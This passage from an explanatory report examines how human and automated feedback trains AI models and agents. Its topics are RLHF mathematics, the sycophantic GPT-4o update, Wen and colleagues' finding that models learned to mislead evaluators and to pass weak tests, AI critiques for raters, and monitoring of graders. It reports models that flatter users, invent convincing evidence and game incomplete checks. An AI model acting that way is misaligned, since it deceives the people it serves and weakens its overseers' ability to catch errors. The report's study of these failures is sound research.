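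The main objection to limits set in advance is that they cover only what somebody foresaw. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* reports that scholars consider harms from autonomous AI more important and harder to anticipate. For example, a rule about permitted access would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from improvising their message board in the Hugging Face incident.

The retailer could require approval for every type of action that its rules do not mention. This would catch the cancellation of the boots if the rules did not mention cancellations, but it would also bring back many of the prompts that the rules were meant to replace. It would not catch a new, harmful use of a permitted action. Baum and colleagues rely on inspection and revision to close such gaps over time, and they acknowledge that an agenda may create an illusion of control. The retailer can add a rule about cancellations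 after discovering the mistake, but by then another customer may have bought the last pair of boots.

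## What happens when reviewers' verdicts train the model?

If the retailer uses its employees' verdicts to train the next version of a system, one employee's mistake can affect thousands of later customers.

### Labels, comparisons and verdicts on runs

People supply the labels that a discriminative system learns to predict. The fraud team, for example, marks old claims as "fraud" or "honest". In the earlier example, 123 of 1,000 decisions were still wrong after the team's review, so a model trained on those decisions would learn from a set in which about 12% of the labels were wrong. Of these, 28 would be the previous model's mistakes that the team had let through, and the new model would learn to repeat them.

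A generative system's task often has no single correct output, so raters, the reviewers whose verdicts go into training, read two drafts and pick the better one. Developers rely on comparisons partly because people can usually judge an output faster than they can write an ideal one, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) notes. For an agent, raters can judge either the outcome of a run or its separate steps.

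Training on reviewers' verdicts, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually has three stages. First, people compare outputs. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the main model writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

### From comparisons to rewards

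The standard preference model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each output a reward *r*. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it in this form:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a larger difference moves the probability closer to 0% or 100%.

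Suppose raters compare two drafts of the refund reply. In draft A, the model admits that it could not find the refund deadline and leaves a gap for the employee. In draft B, it invents a deadline. Raters find the invention 40% of the time and then choose A. Whenever they miss it, they choose B, which looks complete. Draft B therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, and its reward is higher by

*r*_B − *r*_A = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

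For any detection rate *d*, the difference is ln((1 − *d*) / *d*). This difference favours the draft with the hidden fault whenever raters find the fault less than half the time, as happened with many of the errors in the experiments described earlier. If raters found the invented deadline 80% of the time, draft B's reward would be 1.39 lower than draft A's, and training would discourage the model from inventing deadlines.

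The final stage of training can turn a modest preference into a near-constant habit. Developers commonly maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × e^(β*r*(*y*)),

where π₀(*y*) is the original probability of response *y*, π(*y*) is the new one, and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. If the model originally wrote the two kinds of draft equally often, training multiplies the odds of an invented deadline by 1.5^β. The share of drafts with an invented deadline is then 60% for a β of 1, 88% for a β of 5 and 98% for a β of 10.

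Shapira and colleagues use this mathematics to explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. If raters' choices lead to a higher average reward for agreeing with false beliefs than for correcting them, weak optimisation makes the model more sycophantic. Under strong optimisation, a few responses with extremely high rewards can matter more than the average. The effect nearly disappears on questions where the original model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because training has little variation to select from.

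In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

### Random errors and shared ones

Raters' choices can be unstable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded preferences, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that, in one dataset, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. It suggests giving raters some items twice to find the ones they have no stable opinion on.

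Random errors weaken the reward but do not usually reverse it. If 90% of raters prefer draft A, its reward advantage is 2.20. If a sixth of the labels then flip at random, A wins only 77% of comparisons and its advantage falls to 1.19, but it still ranks first. Wu found a similar pattern in tests on two kinds of model, where a sixth to a third of the labels had to be corrupt before the reward signal halved. Accuracy at ranking pairs barely changed, so a developer who monitored only that accuracy would not notice the weaker signal.

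Errors that raters share are worse than random ones, because collecting more comparisons doesn't average them out. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models used to predict human preferences chose structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. It traces such biases to imbalances in the human choices used for training. Working conditions might add other shared biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes the hypothesis that raters under sustained psychological strain favour responses that offer emotional validation.

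### Did preference training teach models to mislead?

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and ten people ten minutes to judge each program. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

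| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Story questions** | Judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Story questions** | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programming** | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. When the trained models' answers were wrong, the arguments for them were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not less diligent.

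Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received no story at all, so it could not check whether an answer was true and could reward little except how persuasive the argument sounded.

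Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with full stories, a newer model and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while real performance falls. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy was near chance but reward hacking did not return, so the missing text alone did not explain the reward hacking.

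Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the test with people. The programming experiment had milder problems, including cut-off task descriptions and a length limit that may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen's results are therefore better evidence of what can happen when a grader cannot check the truth than of how often it happens in ordinary training.

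In a test about products for sale, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that preference training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and selectively true statements. By contrast, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no consistent rise in faked answers after preference training, though it compared only six published model versions, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

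### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, is a clearer example. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often identifies a real problem, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not establish how much the ratings contributed.

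Before the launch, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

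The trial users' responses could not have been an independent check on the ratings, because both measured whether users liked the answers. Paid raters may have their own biases, but they can follow instructions to reward correctness. Chandna and colleagues stress that training on users' ratings differs importantly from training on paid raters' judgments.

### Judging outcomes or steps

For the refund agent, an outcome verdict might cover whether the right customer got her $180, while separate step verdicts would cover the search for her order, the courier check, the choice of account and the payment. Training on outcome verdicts is called outcome supervision, and training on step verdicts is called process supervision.

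An outcome verdict takes little effort to give, but it does not show where a mistake occurred. If a ten-step run fails because of one bad step, a single low score discourages all ten. The developer needs many runs before training favors the good steps over the bad one. Outcome verdicts can also reward luck. If 95 of 100 claims are genuine, an agent that pays all of them without checking the courier's record will be right 95 times.

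A convenient measure of the outcome can make this worse. Suppose the retailer counts a run as successful if the customer does not complain. The agent that pays everyone gets a perfect score. A more careful agent that refuses the five false claims may get five complaints, so training would favour the agent that pays everyone.

Verdicts on individual steps show where a run went wrong, and training on them can penalise a bad step even when the result is good. But judging every step takes more work than judging only the result, and a reviewer who goes by whether a step seems reasonable may approve a mistaken step or reject an unfamiliar but correct one.

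| Error | Outcome verdict | Step verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent skips the courier check on a genuine claim** | Unseen | Seen only with a list of required steps |
| **The agent takes the account number from a stranger's file** | Seen if the reviewer checks who received the money | Seen if the reviewer checks whose file it was |
| **The agent also cancels the order for boots** | Unseen if the reviewer checks only the payment | Seen if the reviewer reads every action |
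| **The bank rejects the payment after the run ends** | Seen if the reviewer waits for the result | Unseen |
| **The agent and the reviewer use the same outdated policy** | Unseen | Unseen |

Wen's programming experiment shows the risk of an incomplete outcome check. The problems had an average of 34 tests, but the reward required a program to pass only the two simplest. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the trained models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The retailer could reward an agent only if the bank record shows the right payment, the log shows the courier check, and no other order has changed. Software can check all three, so people could spend their time on cases the rules do not cover.

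### AI-written critiques for raters

Raters might find more faults if another model pointed them out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in summaries, some of which contained a deliberately hidden flaw. People who saw eight AI-written critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people who saw none.

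Under the assumptions of the two-draft example, this would reduce the extra reward for hiding a fault from 0.99 to 0.20. Training would still favour hiding the fault, but much less strongly.

The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. But people made more criticisms with help, so the number of invalid ones rose too, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The models also did not point out every flaw they could detect when asked whether an answer was faulty, and larger models did not clearly close this gap.

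McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, still caught more of the bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more petty objections than people did. Contractors who worked with it found about as many problems as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. McAleese and colleagues found a tradeoff between catching real problems and avoiding invented ones, and did not know which balance would be best for training.

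They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem and a person rechecked the answer, that person substantially lowered its rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second rater did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference exaggerates the critic's effect on raters, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Still, the result shows that a critic can help choose which answers to recheck.

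Neither experiment tested whether critiques lead to a better model. McAleese and colleagues assumed they would, but warned that critics might give raters new, consistent biases.

More recent evidence comes mainly from reviews of scientific papers. Survey respondents in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) valued AI reviews for being thorough but complained about nitpicking and factual errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one expert praised the AI reviews' technical judgment but thought human reviewers made points that come only from years of experience.

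A critique may also make raters' judgments too similar. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers' ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish an effect, but this kind of agreement could lead raters to miss more faults as a group. If three raters work independently and each finds a fault 40% of the time, the chance that at least one finds it is 78%. If all three follow a critique that finds it 60% of the time, the chance falls to 60%, even though each rater has improved. Raters could avoid some of this loss by recording their own view before they see the critique.

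### A feedback loop of careless approvals

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop between tired reviewers and agents. A tired reviewer approves work quickly, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success. Training then favours work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. This encourages reviewers to check even less, so the next round of training uses worse verdicts.

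The preference formula shows how the loop could strengthen itself without any developer intending it. When raters find a hidden fault 40% of the time, hiding it earns an extra reward of 0.41. If easier-looking work lowers the detection rate to 20%, the extra reward rises to 1.39.

Testers caught Anthropic's planted commands less often late in a session, which is some evidence for the first step in the argument, that many prompts lead to careless approval. The next step is that developers train on approval. OpenAI trained on thumbs-up ratings, but that doesn't show that developers also train agents on answers to approval prompts. People may give those answers just to keep the agent working.

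The link from raters' preferences to the model's behaviour has the strongest support. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically under what conditions training amplifies a bias, and their experiments support the result. The GPT-4o update is also consistent with it.

Evidence also suggests that pleasing outputs can weaken scrutiny. Participants in Steyvers's study became more confident when explanations were longer, but no better at spotting wrong answers. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. These studies concern chatbots, and an agent's plan or log might affect reviewers differently.

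Mitchell and colleagues present the complete loop as a potential problem but did not test it. Testing it would require training an agent on reviewers' approvals for several rounds and planting comparable errors in each. If the loop exists, reviewers should find fewer of the planted errors with each round, and fewer than reviewers of an agent trained on carefully checked verdicts.

Developers can try to break the loop without waiting for that test. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against independent measures of how well people are reviewing. The retailer could, for example, exclude verdicts from sessions when an employee missed a planted error. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

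### What people inspect when software does the grading

Even in ordinary preference training, people never see most of the responses that the reward model scores. Some developers replace human raters with language models or use automated tests as the reward. People then have to inspect the grader as well as the model it trains.

Reviewers can start by checking what information the grader receives. Chandna and colleagues became suspicious when a trained model chose the same letter in about 98% of its answers. They traced the problem to the shortened stories in the code, then found that the reward model grading the answers was given no story. The reward kept rising during training, so it did not reveal the problem.

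People can also check a sample of the grader's verdicts. If 1% of the verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. But if people recognise only 44% of the errors, as experts did when checking a language model's ratings of teaching videos, the chance that they find at least one falls to about 73%. Reading the highest-scoring responses separately also makes sense, because training pushes the model towards them and any trick that fools the grader is likely to appear there.

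Another language model may not reliably check the grader. Wu tested 15 models as judges and found that many failed to notice swapped preferences when they could no longer see their earlier reasoning. Under explicit social pressure, they accepted the swaps almost every time.

People also inspect the finished model before release. In May 2025, OpenAI said that experts chat with each new model, safety evaluators deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, and a small number of users take part in trials. It also runs automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if other measurements looked good.

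Reading a few outputs may not be enough, because convincing errors can fool developers as well as raters. Wen and colleagues therefore tried an automated detector that examines a model's internal activity. A similar detector had reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but the one Wen and colleagues tried was hardly better than guessing on their models.
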